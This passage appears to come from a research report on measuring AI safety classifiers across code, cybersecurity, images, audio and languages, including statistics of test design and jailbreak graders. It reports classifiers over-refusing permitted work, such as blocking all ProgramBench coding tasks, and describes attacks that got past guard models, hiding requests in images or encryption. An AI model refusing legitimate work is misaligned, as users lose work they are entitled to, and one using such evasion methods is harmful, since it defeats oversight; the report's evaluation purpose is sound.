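| Azure Content Safety | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| **Mean of all 19** | **42.4%** | **41.2%** | **33.7%** | **32.3%** | **29.4%** | **60.9%** |

Average recall was lowest for code and highest for cybersecurity. All 19 classifiers had lower recall on code than on cybersecurity.

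The likely reason is that the two sets contain different kinds of harm. The cybersecurity examples involve malware, phishing and attacks on computer systems, which most guard models learn to recognize. The code examples involve insecure or biased programs, and the team based its rules partly on CWE, a public catalog of common software weaknesses. A request for a login page that stores passwords carelessly doesn't sound malicious, and many guard models' policies don't prohibit it. Much of the low recall on code may therefore reflect a mismatch between the benchmark's policy and the guard model's, though a company that wants to catch insecure code would still be poorly protected.

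Newer versions of a guard model aren't reliably better on code. Meta's Llama Guard had an F1 score on code of 28.3 in its first version, 51.0 in its second, 13.8 in the 8-billion-parameter model of its third, and 39.0 in its fourth. A developer who upgraded from the second version to that third-version model because it did better on social media would have lost most of their protection on code.

Consistent performance across subjects isn't necessarily good either. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model had an F1 between 46 and 52 in every subject, mainly because it performs near chance on all of them. The benchmark has about as many harmful examples as harmless ones, so flipping a coin would give an F1 of about 50. The model's average F1 was higher than that of the 8-billion-parameter version, and Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that larger guard models aren't always better, but that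 average is also near chance.

Guard models did somewhat better when they saw more context. Kang and colleagues compared single requests with whole conversations for the 14 guard models that had performed reasonably well. On conversations, 12 of them had a higher F1 for code and 13 for cybersecurity.

Attacks widened the gap between code and cybersecurity for most of the stronger guard models. The team took harmful examples that five of these models had all caught and added text designed to fool them. On code, the attacks got past both LLM Guard and the larger Granite Guardian 99% of the time, but on cybersecurity they got past LLM Guard only 37% of the time. They worked much less often against WildGuard, 21% of the time on code and less than 10% on cybersecurity. The larger Granite Guardian had the highest F1 on code before the attacks, so anyone choosing a model by that score would have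 picked one of the easiest to fool.

All these examples are synthetic, and the same methods produced the harmful and harmless ones. Real requests for insecure code may be easier or harder to recognize.

### Why attack code and defensive code look alike

A defender who wants to fix a software vulnerability has to find it first. They often then write a short program that triggers the flaw, to prove that it is real and to check later that the repair works. An attacker takes the same two steps and then turns the program into a working attack. Until that last step, the defender's and the attacker's requests can be identical. Even a published repair can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was.

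Companies hire testers to break into their networks, which involves guessing passwords, gaining extra privileges and moving from one machine to another. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic writes that the difference between this work and a real attack lies in who is doing it and who authorized it. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify either.

This sets a limit that better training can't remove. Suppose 1,000 people paste in the same code and ask for its vulnerabilities, and 990 are defenders and 10 are attackers. No threshold can separate identical texts, so the classifier has to flag all the requests or none of them. Flagging them all catches every attacker but gives a false positive rate of 100%, while flagging none gives no false positives and zero recall. The problem with graduate-level chemistry is at least partly different, because a classifier with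 more expertise could recognize that an exam question is harmless.

Developers can get around the limit by using information from outside the conversation. Anthropic gives vetted organizations access to models with fewer restrictions, which in effect sorts users before the classifier processes their requests.

For everyone else, the company divides cyber requests into four tiers. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as breaking into systems, even though security professionals break into systems every day. They should allow many low-risk uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, but block a large fraction of them as a safety margin. The fourth tier, benign uses, includes debugging, secure coding and asking about old vulnerabilities.

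Under this policy, blocking ordinary debugging is a false positive. The new classifier's extra flags in June were therefore a loss of accuracy on harmless code, unlike the blocks on biology at launch. Anthropic accepted this loss to stop a technique it considered minor. It said the technique had allowed only routine defensive work and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

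Anthropic also uses clues that tend to separate attackers from defenders. Defenders usually have a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, while attackers often have only the compiled binary, the machine-readable version that customers receive. With Opus 5, released later that summer, Anthropic began allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code while still blocking them in binaries. The rule is imperfect because attackers can read open-source code and some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries.

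A rule like this can also block tasks unrelated to attacks. According to BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, the classifiers blocked all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a coding benchmark that involves reconstructing programs from binaries, because they treated the tasks as security-sensitive.

### False positives in coding work

The two Gemini probes compared earlier rarely flagged short, everyday coding prompts, but they flagged about a tenth of short security questions. As in chemistry, the false positives were concentrated where harmless requests resemble attacks.

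Fable 5 answered all 15 computer security questions in the seconds0 test, while Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on cybersecurity questions. These results seem to conflict, probably because the two tests used different kinds of requests. Anthropic's benign tier includes multiple-choice questions about widely taught concepts, but not practical tasks that involve finding or exploiting flaws. A single figure for "cybersecurity" would hide this difference.

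Anthropic tested several kinds of cyber request separately for Fable 5.1. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cascade of a probe and a language model caught essentially all the harmful examples in a test that covered the prohibited and high-risk tiers.

To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models and had a language model select the purely defensive ones, such as those that involved repairing known flaws or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the gap with Opus 5 partly to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

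Real sessions are better evidence than invented prompts, but the language model that selected the defensive sessions might misjudge the same borderline cases as the classifier does. If the model left out a defender's session because the code looked suspicious, a false positive on that session would not be counted, and the measured false positive rate would be too low.

Outside reports also point to fewer interruptions in later models. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer classifier interventions with Opus 5 than with Fable 5 (a separate figure from the 85% cut in biology fallbacks). In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the classifier trigger rate on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, about 20.9% of tasks fell back with Fable 5, according to BestHub, compared with 23 of 267 (8.6%) with Fable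 5.1, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

The improvement was uneven. On another technical benchmark, SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks still involved a fallback with Fable 5.1. Counting those tasks as failures cut the model's score from 22.90% to 10.69%, while the company's overall index fell only from 67.87% to 66.85%. Based on the published figures, Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), compared with 32 solved of the 195 that involved a weaker model (16%). The flagged tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference.

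## Do classifiers work as well on images and audio?

Recent multimodal classifiers catch harmful requests that are spoken or put in a picture about as often as written ones. They do much worse on some kinds of video, on harm that depends on who is speaking, and on text and images that are harmless separately but dangerous together. There is far less evidence for images, audio and video than for text. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier safety benchmarks, but only two of them test classifiers rather than AI models themselves, and both contain only text.

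### What a transcript or caption leaves out

A simple way to screen speech is to transcribe it and run a text classifier on the transcript. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) points out that this discards tone of voice, emotion and background sounds. "I know where you live" could be a friendly remark or a threat, but the transcript is the same. Screening an image by its caption has a similar problem, since a caption like "A man holding a sign" leaves out the words on the sign.

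An image and a piece of text can each be harmless alone but harmful together. For example, a photo of antifreeze is harmless, and so is the question "How much of this should I put in my roommate's coffee?" when the photo shows sugar. A system that checks the photo and the question separately could pass both when the question is about antifreeze.

Some developers therefore use one classifier for text, images, video and audio, as in *OmniGuard* (2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). Adding the other modalities doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on text much. The smaller *GuardReasoner-Omni* model had an average F1 of 83.75% on text prompts, compared with 84.33% for the best text-only guard model in the same test. A company that generates images can also check the images it generates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that screens all text and image inputs, and then the finished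 image before the user sees it.

### The same request as text, speech, image and video

A test has to keep the content the same to isolate the effect of modality. Avinash and colleagues did this by using a speech generator to turn their text examples into recordings. They varied the accent, emotion and speaking rate, and added background noise such as traffic to some recordings. Their toxicity test has 6,007 texts and 5,993 recordings made from them, so a classifier's results on the two are comparable.

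However, each recording keeps the label of its text, whatever the tone. If an angry voice turns a harmless sentence into a threat, the label is still "harmless". A test like this can show whether a classifier works despite accents and noise, but not whether it detects harm that wouldn't appear in a transcript.

The images and texts in *Protect* differ in content and in the share that is harmful. In the toxicity test, 67% of the images are harmful, compared with 7% of the texts. F1 scores on the two therefore aren't comparable. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both would score 0.94 on the images and 0.71 on the texts.

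Wang and colleagues compared more modalities, testing seven general-purpose models and eight dedicated guardrails on harmful requests. Much of the material came from Omni-SafetyBench, which presents the same requests in different modalities. The table shows recall for six of the models.

| Model | Text | Audio | Image | Video | Text and image | Text and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 93% | 95% | 31% | 95% | 86% |
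| MiMo-V2.5 | 89% | 89% | 96% | 65% | 90% | 79% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (7B) | 87% | 99% | 97% | 8% | 98% | 73% |
| OmniGuard (7B) | 86% | 95% | 93% | 26% | 44% | 53% |
| MultiGuard | 96% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | 98% | 95% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| **Mean of all models tested** | **86%** | **90%** | **89%** | **42%** | **83%** | **76%** |

The high scores of MultiGuard and the small Qwen model are misleading because both flag most inputs, even those with no harmful content. When the team replaced the content of harmful inputs with blank images, silence or meaningless text, MultiGuard still flagged an average of 77% across the four modalities and the Qwen model 87%. The other 11 models that can process video averaged 88% recall on text but only 31% on video alone. Including MultiGuard and the Qwen model raises the video average to 42%.

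A classifier's performance on one set of videos may be a poor predictor of its performance on another. GuardReasoner-Omni caught only 8% of the harmful videos in this test but had an F1 of 0.97 on SafeWatch, a different video dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on video safety data doesn't transfer well to unfamiliar datasets.

Adding text to a video raised recall considerably, for example from 31% to 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this gain may come from the wording of the text. In a separate test, Gemini flagged 14% of harmless videos paired with ordinary questions, but 59% of those paired with instructions typical of multimodal jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown.

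### Harm that appears only in combination

The hardest inputs in the benchmark, apart from those involving encryption, come from SIUO, a dataset in which a safe text and a safe image are harmful together. Average recall was 39% on SIUO, compared with 63% on VLSBench, which pairs unsafe images with safe text.

Models that caught more of the SIUO pairs also tended to flag more harmless images. The table shows SIUO recall and the false positive rate on ordinary images, first with normal questions and then with jailbreak-style wording such as "What is the best way to conduct the activity in the image."

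| Model | Harmful pairs caught | Harmless flagged, normal question | Harmless flagged, jailbreak-style wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni (7B) | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 37% | 12% | 25% |
| OmniGuard (7B) | 8% | 3% | 3% |

GuardReasoner-Omni's 73% is therefore weak evidence that it can recognize harm that comes from combining text and image. Gemini caught almost as many harmful pairs with half as many false positives on the same kind of wording, but its 37% false positive rate would still be a serious nuisance to people who ask innocent questions about their photos. OmniGuard has low false positive rates but offers almost no protection against this type of harm.

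Attackers can also hide a request by typing it into an image. Average recall was 78% on FigStep, a jailbreak dataset of such images, and 43% on MML, which also encrypts the request. Recall was similarly low, at 41%, on encrypted requests sent as text, so encryption seems to be a bigger obstacle than the image. But the datasets contain different requests, so this comparison is rough.

### Voices and sounds

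Audio can be harmful because of who is speaking. A sexual remark is more serious in a child's voice, and a false statement becomes an impersonation in a politician's cloned voice. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 10,000 recordings that includes such cases. The benchmark also includes sounds without speech, such as gunfire and screams, for which a transcript is useless.

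Their own guardrail has two parts. One detects voices and sounds directly from the recording, and the other transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Rules then combine the scores. A rule might flag a recording only if the scores for "child's voice" and "sexual content" both exceed their thresholds. This lets a company change its policy without retraining either part.

The table shows accuracy on two parts of the benchmark and on Nemotron-Audio, an outside test of content safety in audio.

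| System | Risky voice combined with harmful content | Sounds without speech | Nemotron-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 87.6% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 74.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 72.0% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |

The drop from 90% to 36% for Gemini 3 exaggerates how much harmful content would get past it, because the first column requires a system to identify both the voice and the content correctly. If a system recognizes a terrorist threat but not the celebrity whose voice delivers it, its answer counts as wrong, though it might still have blocked the recording. In outside tests whose categories didn't match the team's, a system only had to classify content as safe or unsafe.

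The benchmark also favors AudioGuard. The team trained AudioGuard on the benchmark's risk categories and, when building the benchmark, kept only the harmful recordings that ordinary transcript-based moderation had failed to flag.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. On recordings from tests of the voice generator ElevenLabs, AudioGuard was 89.0% accurate overall, but its sound detector alone was 79.0% accurate. That should be impossible if an overall answer counts as correct only when the sound detector is also correct. The exact numbers therefore call for some caution, but it's plausible that general-purpose models are bad at recognizing risky voices.

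### OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse

Platforms can find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of earlier material. This doesn't work for new images, so platforms also use classifiers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* distinguishes classifiers trained on real abuse images from those that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second kind lets developers avoid handling illegal material but can miss images in which the child's face isn't visible.

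On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier of the first kind. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting hub for child sexual abuse material, gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any classifier of such material. ROOST isn't neutral, because it makes a free review tool that included OpenAI's classifier at launch.

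The card breaks results down by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those tagged as other racial groups. The signal therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, roughly two and a half to four times the miss rate of 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups.

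Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test set resembles reality. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap but argue that it should investigate the cause and show improvement. They also expect other classifiers to have similar biases, though their developers don't publish the figures that would confirm this. One of the article's five authors, Camille François, works at ROOST.

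That expectation has some independent support. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* describes University of Bristol research that found existing detection tools often do worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. But classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's police database, could have different gaps.

The cause of OpenAI's gap is unclear. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the result can't show whether skin tone causes the gap. Images in different groups might also differ in quality or in the type of abuse.

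Recall alone can't show whether lowering the threshold for images tagged as Black would fix the problem or whether the classifier needs better training. False positive rates for each group would help settle this.

OpenAI separates offline evaluation, on a labeled test set, from online evaluation, on images that users upload. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the online evaluation to estimate that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9). The estimate doesn't give the miss rate, because both tools could miss the same abusive images.

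Precision can differ greatly between the two evaluations, as OpenAI explains in the card, because abuse images are much rarer among ordinary uploads than in a test set built from criminal cases.

Three companies also tested the classifier before launch, but their results measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit measured recall and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules.

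ROOST notes that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which would let people compare classifiers from different developers.

Earlier evidence on demographic gaps in image filters mostly concerned false positives. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three filters for sexual or otherwise inappropriate images, using only harmless photographs. One filter wrongly flagged 7.5% of images in a web collection, and its false positive rate was 17.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. Many of the flagged women were doing everyday things such as eating or playing sports. The same filter flagged only one of 11,685 images without people.

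All three filters flagged women more often than men, and the study also found higher false positive rates for younger and lighter-skinned people. The team couldn't measure miss rates because it lacked a properly labeled set of inappropriate images.

The results on skin tone don't necessarily conflict with those for OpenAI's classifier, because they measure opposite errors. One study found more harmless photos wrongly flagged for lighter-skinned people, while the other found more abusive images missed among those tagged as Black. A classifier that gave lower scores to images of darker-skinned people would produce both results. But the two systems have different tasks, so it's uncertain whether they share this pattern.

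## When is a difference between regimes real?

A classifier can score worse in one regime than in another without actually being worse there. The gap may come from chance, harder test inputs, or mistakes in the test labels.

### What 15 questions can show

In the small test of Claude Fable 5 described earlier, testers asked 15 questions in each of eight exam subjects and counted how many the safeguards blocked. For each subject, a 95% confidence interval gives the range of true block rates reasonably compatible with that count. If testers repeated the procedure many times with new random questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

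The simplest formula for an interval fails here, because it gives a width of zero when a classifier blocks all 15 questions. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 80% to 100% |
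| Virology | 11 | 48% to 89% |
| College chemistry | 9 | 36% to 80% |
| College medicine | 8 | 30% to 75% |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security (each) | 0 | 0% to 20% |

seconds0 lists as a key finding that the safeguards blocked biology more than virology, but the evidence for this is weak. The safeguards let through four of the 30 questions in these two subjects, all of them about virology. If the true rates were equal, the chance that all four would come from virology is 1,365/27,405, or 5%. They could just as easily have all come from biology, so the chance of a split this lopsided in either direction is 10%. This calculation is called Fisher's exact test, and its result is a p-value. Researchers usually want a p-value below 5% before they call a difference significant. For biology and mathematics, the p-value is about one in 78 million.

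Even these figures slightly overstate how certain the results are, because they assume a random sample. Instead, seconds0 took the first 15 questions in each subject, and neighboring questions may resemble each other.

### The cost of a fine breakdown

Reporting separate results for every combination of four input lengths, three modalities, 20 languages and eight subjects would require 4 × 3 × 20 × 8 = 1,920 results.

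If a classifier flags none of n harmless inputs, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate F solves (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless inputs per cell without a single false positive, or 5.8 million for all the cells. More may be needed, because a classifier with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 inputs without an error only 22% of the time. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 points takes fewer examples, about 140 harmful inputs per cell, but harmful inputs are harder to collect.

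In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao (2026) applied the same formula to activation probes that monitor AI agents. Certifying a false positive rate of at most 5% takes 59 harmless cases, and certifying at most 10% takes 29. One of the tests had only 23, so no threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly did not count the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

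These numbers refer to independent cases, but test sets often contain many inputs from the same source. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed a speech recognition test with 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender interacted, meaning their effects on the error rate didn't simply add up. That evidence disappeared when they first averaged each speaker's recordings.

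Translations of one prompt, or copies of it padded to different lengths, are related in the same way. They are useful for comparing languages or lengths, because differences between prompts cancel out. But a thousand versions of 50 prompts provide little evidence of how the classifier would handle other prompts.

### Many comparisons produce false gaps

A single comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists. With 40 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false gap is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

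Picking out the largest gap between regimes exaggerates the effect of random noise. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common measures of how much performance varies between groups are biased upward, because noise adds to the variation. Suppose a classifier's true recall is 90% in each of 20 languages, and testers use 100 harmful prompts per language. On average, the best and worst languages will appear to differ by about 11 points, and the worst will appear to have a recall of about 84%. A worst-regime figure is therefore too pessimistic when each regime has few examples.

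The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.125%. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5%/k (where k is the number of comparisons), the second with 5%/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

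The eight subjects in the Fable 5 test form 28 pairs. The p-value for medicine against mathematics is 0.22%, which narrowly misses the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.18%. Under Holm's method, 12 pairs with smaller p-values come first, so the cutoff for this pair is 0.31% and the difference is significant. In total, 16 pairs pass, and each consists of one of the four subjects with blocks (biology, virology, chemistry and medicine) and one of the four without. The test can therefore show which subjects trigger the safeguards, but it can't rank those four.

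A stricter cutoff also misses more real gaps, which is serious when a gap leaves some users unprotected. I would be wary of dismissing a suspicious regime just because its gap is no longer significant after correction.

A second test on fresh inputs is a better response. It also removes the upward bias, because the new results were not used to choose the regime.

### Fewer cells, or shared information

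The easiest remedy is to choose a small number of cells before looking at the results. Reporting each property separately takes 4 + 3 + 20 + 8 = 35 results instead of 1,920. Each input counts toward four results, one per property, so 60,000 well-balanced harmless inputs would provide 3,000 for each language and more for each length, modality and subject. The full breakdown would require about 100 times as many inputs.

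This approach can miss failures that occur only when certain conditions are combined. A classifier might handle long English documents and short Swahili prompts but fail on long Swahili documents. Developers can add a few combinations that attackers are likely to try, as long as they choose them before seeing the results, because choosing afterward is in effect making all 1,920 comparisons.

Another remedy is to let related cells inform each other. Herlihy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a set of 5,000 diabetes patients, which sounds like plenty. It includes 620 women over 80, but only six of them are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten patients. Their method, structured regression, works in three steps:

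1. Compute the metric separately in each cell, and estimate how much it would vary by chance.
2. Model each cell's value as a sum of effects that it shares with other cells, such as an effect of age, plus an adjustment for that cell alone.
3. Choose the effects and adjustments that minimize the following sum:

Σ (modeled value − measured value)² / variance + λ × Σ |effects and adjustments|

The first term keeps the model close to the measurements, especially in large cells, where the variance is low. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes large effects. If λ is zero, the model reproduces the separate results, and if λ is very large, every cell gets the same value. The team picks a λ in between by fitting the model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. For a safety classifier, the estimate for long Swahili documents would also use results from other long documents and other Swahili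 text.

On the diabetes data, the method gave much more accurate estimates for small cells, and confidence intervals that were up to 20% narrower but still reliable. Narrowing an interval by 20% would normally take about 1.6 times as much data, so the method can't make up for having only five examples per cell.

Two older methods that pull each result toward the average did about as well. One of them, empirical Bayes, uses this formula:

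estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (measured value − average)

Here τ is how much the true values vary between cells, and σ is the random error in this cell. Suppose the average recall is 90% and τ is 5 points. If a classifier catches 19 of 25 harmful inputs (76%) in one cell, σ is about 6 points and the estimate is 84%. If it catches 304 of 400 (also 76%), the estimate is 77%.

These estimates are more accurate on average, but they overstate the classifier's performance in a small cell where it really does fail. Developers who use them should therefore publish the raw counts too.

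### Equal skill can produce unequal scores

A gap far too large to be due to chance does not necessarily mean that the classifier is less skilled in one regime. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups whose data differ.

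Suppose a classifier outputs the exact probability that each input is harmful and flags every input above 50%. In one regime, half of the inputs have a 95% chance of being harmful and half have a 5% chance. In another, the chances are 70% and 30%, perhaps because short prompts leave out the context. Prevalence is 50% in both, but recall is 95% in the first regime and 70% in the second. No classifier could be more accurate with the same information, so the gap comes entirely from the inputs.

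Recall also depends on the mix of harms in a regime. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of violent threats and 60% of fraud in both English and Hindi. If threats make up 80% of the harmful English examples and 40% of the Hindi ones, and the rest are fraud, recall is 88% in English and 74% in Hindi.

Pfohl and colleagues control for such differences by reweighting the whole test set to match one group's mix, then comparing the result with that group's actual result. In the example, reweighting the test set to the Hindi mix of threats and fraud gives a recall of 74%, so the mix explains the entire gap. The item response model described earlier similarly separates a prompt's difficulty from the effect of its language.

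Reweighting works only if testers control for the right property. When the team tried it on predictions from US census data, differences in the input data explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income, but generally not for predicting enrollment in public health insurance.

An explained gap can still be harmful. The classifier in the example may be bad at detecting fraud because its developer collected too few examples, but Hindi speakers are less protected whatever the reason. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't always distinguish a poorly trained model from an inherently hard problem. The raw figure is the right one for judging how well a regime is protected, and the reweighted figure helps explain why.

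Both figures can be wrong if testers selected the data in a biased way. For example, a benchmark may contain only inputs that an earlier filter missed, and that filter may have worked better in some languages than in others. Correcting for this requires assumptions about how the selection worked.

### Labels that are worse in some regimes

Testers also need to know which inputs are really harmful. If a share q of the inputs labeled harmful are labeled correctly, and the classifier's errors are unrelated to the labeling errors, then:

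measured recall = q × true recall + (1 − q) × false positive rate

Labeling errors alone can make a classifier's recall appear to differ between two languages. Suppose its true recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1% in both. If 98% of the examples labeled harmful are actually harmful in one language and 80% are in the other, its measured recall is 88% in the first and 72% in the second.

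People agree less on safety labels in some languages than in others. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), native speakers labeled 100 responses per language as safe or not. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish, 0.72 in German and 0.70 in Bengali.

Large tests mostly rely on automated graders, which are language models that label responses. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes that compared one such grader with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 6.7% in Korean, and on no more than 5% in four of the languages. In every language, the tested models' safety scores were within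 about 10 to 15 points of their English scores, so the grader's errors could be as large as the gaps between languages. The grader's most common error was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The human labels weren't perfect either, since most languages had few annotators and some annotators changed their minds on a second reading.

An agreement score pooled across languages can hide a language in which the grader barely works. *IndicSafe* (2026) validated its grader for 12 South Asian languages with a single such score, about 0.64. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared two graders on the same responses and found them highly consistent overall. The numbers of responses they labeled safe were close in English (305 and 307) but further apart in Swahili (88 and 111),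 where they also marked another 94 and 71 responses as invalid.

### A grader that never saw a successful attack

A grader can have high overall agreement with a reference and still miss what it is supposed to detect. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders the same 900 responses to jailbreak attempts and asked them to label each as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B never chose compliance, yet it agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the responses. The reference grader labeled 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a grader that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with it almost as often.

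The share of another model's responses that graders labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, so a developer could make that model look much safer just by switching graders.

The errors also depended on the style of the attack. Across the two sets, the reference grader found 41 compliant answers to prompts that disguised the request as fiction. Llama-3.1-8B and another small grader, gemma-2-9b, labeled none of them compliant, probably because the grading instructions described evasive answers as drifting into fiction. A breakdown by format based on either grader would have shown no compliant answers to these prompts.

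Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a grader uses each label, which takes no extra work and would have exposed this failure immediately. The study covered general-purpose models that answered with a single label, so graders trained for the task may not fail this way. The reference grader can also be wrong. On a small sample of the first set, human annotators found compliance in 28.2% of responses, compared with 14.9% for the reference grader.

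Yang Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses:

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The HarmBench classifier, which was trained for grading, did much better than the three general-purpose models, but its 90.1% accuracy in this test may not carry over to others. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that the classifier was only 45% accurate on one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's. They had people label only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Their results therefore overstate how often graders fail on ordinary test data, but they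 show that accuracy varies with the attack, the tested model and the type of harm. Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because they were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

Some graders do well even on difficult material. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six graders on 330 responses, of which none were refusals and 73 were successful attacks. JADES was the most accurate, at 95.2%. JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it labelled as successful attacks were correctly labelled, partly because so few of the 330 were successful.

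### Correcting for the grader's errors

Yang Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the grader's precision to remove false successes. This works only if successes are about as common as in the data used to measure precision. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the 596 responses were harmful and that the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate was about 16%. If only 10% of responses in a new test were harmful, it would report 24%. Multiplying by its precision would give 20%, still twice the true rate. A better correction uses the grader's recall R and false positive rate F:

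true rate = (reported rate − F) / (R − F)

In this example, the formula gives (24.1 − 16) / (97.4 − 16), or 10%. It requires R and F for each regime, so people have to label some responses in every regime.

Few studies compare a grader with human labels on a useful number of responses in each language. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation* had people check 30 responses per language and published only the pooled totals. If a grader matched the human label on 27 of 30 responses in one language, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from 74% to 97%.

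## What do AI developers publish about their classifiers today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish some results for their safety classifiers, but they mostly pool these results or split them by harm category. Results by length or language are rare. The best breakdown by length is in the Gemini probe study described earlier.

### Five documents compared

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that applies a policy its user writes. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers a free moderation service that other companies can use to screen text and images. Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method in which Claude judges its own conversations.

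The table compares these with Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and the Gemini probe study. It separates classifier results from model results.

| Document | Main split of classifier results | Threshold | Results for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
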